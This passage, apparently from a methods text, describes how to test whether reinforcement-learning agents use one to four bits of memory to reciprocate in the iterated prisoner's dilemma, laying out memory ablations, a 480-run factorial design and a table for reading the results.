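To check whether a trained agent uses its memory, the experimenter can freeze its weights, alter the stored bits before each move and measure contingency again. The experimenter can erase the bits by resetting them to their starting values, shuffle them by swapping them with bits from other games at the same round, or replace them with bits from a matching game in which the co-player made the opposite last move.

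These are the expected contingencies against a co-player that cooperates at random half the time, if the starting bits mean "cooperate":

| Agent | Intact | Erased | Shuffled | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat using its memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat that sees the last move directly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A drop after erasing the memory is weak evidence on its own, because the agent may rarely have encountered the blank state in training, and its behaviour may break down for that reason. Shuffling avoids this problem by using ordinary memory contents. Replacement is the strongest test because the experimenter can predict which way each move should change. All the memory bits need to change together, since two of them may store the same information.

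These tests show what one trained agent uses but not what the task requires, so the experimenter still needs to train agents without memory.

With so few states, researchers can also read off the whole strategy. A one-bit agent that chooses its move from its state has only four transitions, one for each combination of state and co-player's move. Koul and colleagues read off the strategies of their converted networks and found that a perfect Pong player needed only three states. Its next state depended only on the current image, so the agent did not use its memory to store the past, although its original network had 32 recurrent units.

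### A full design with 480 runs

This design for the iterated prisoner's dilemma combines the controls. The agents train against the mixture of fixed co-players described above, with these settings:

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0, 1, 2 or 4 bits | 4 |
| Width | 32 or 256 hidden units | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, 0.001 or 0.003 | 3 |
| Seeds | 20 for each combination | 20 |

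This makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 480 runs. Every network has four places for memory bits, and the unused ones always hold 0, so agents of the same width have the same number of weights whatever their memory. The agents learn by policy gradient from the points earned in whole games, which avoids the misleading one-step estimates. Training stops when success rates level off.

The experimenter then freezes each agent and plays it against the random co-player. A run succeeds if the agent's probability of cooperating in round 2 is at least 0.9 higher after the co-player opened with cooperation than after it opened with defection. Tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger can all pass this test, but a measure of contingency over the whole game would miss some of them. The experimenter also records the expected score and repeats the test with the agent's memory erased, shuffled or replaced.

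For each memory size and width, ten seeds from each combination are used to choose the learning rate, and the other ten are used to estimate the success rate. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range tested, the range needs to be extended. Ten seeds can reveal only large differences in success rate, so detecting smaller ones requires more runs at the chosen learning rate.

Theory gives the capacity limits. An agent with zero bits of memory cannot reciprocate, and one bit is enough for the best possible score. Any improvement from adding more memory must therefore come from learnability.

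| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Failure at 0 bits, reliable success at 1, 2 and 4 | Training reaches reciprocity at the smallest sufficient memory |
| Success only from 2 or 4 bits | One bit is enough but hard to learn to use |
| More success with 256 units than with 32 at the same number of bits | Width improves learnability, provided that hand-set weights work at both widths |
| Success at only one learning rate | The apparent threshold depends on tuning |
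| Failure everywhere | Training has failed, and hand-set weights and imitation are the next checks |
| Success at 0 bits | Information about the past is leaking into the choice of move |
| Success that erasing and replacing the bits do not affect | The agent has another source of information about the past |
| Full cooperation at 0 bits with a contingency of 0 | Cooperation without reciprocity, as expected |

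If one-bit agents fail, 20 more runs at each width can start from weights set by hand to play tit-for-tat. Retaliation does not lower the agent's payoff here, because the only co-player that defects after the agent has cooperated is the one that always defects. If the hand-set agents keep tit-for-tat, the earlier agents failed because they did not find it, but if they lose it, the learning rule or its settings need to be checked.

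Repeating the 480 runs in self-play would show the effect of a co-player that also learns. If one-bit agents reciprocate with the fixed mixture but defect in self-play, they do not need more memory. It would be more useful to change the co-players next, for example by adding random fixed opponents, as Weis and colleagues did.

The experiment also needs a case where one bit is known to be too little, to check that it can detect such a limit. Long games against always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat provide one. An agent gets the best long-run average against all three if it defects until the co-player first cooperates, keeps defecting until the co-player next defects, and then cooperates for good. This takes three states. A one-bit agent that chooses its move from its state can play only memory-one strategies, and as calculated earlier, none of these gets the best average against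 all three. The advantage of two bits over one should therefore remain however long the agents train.
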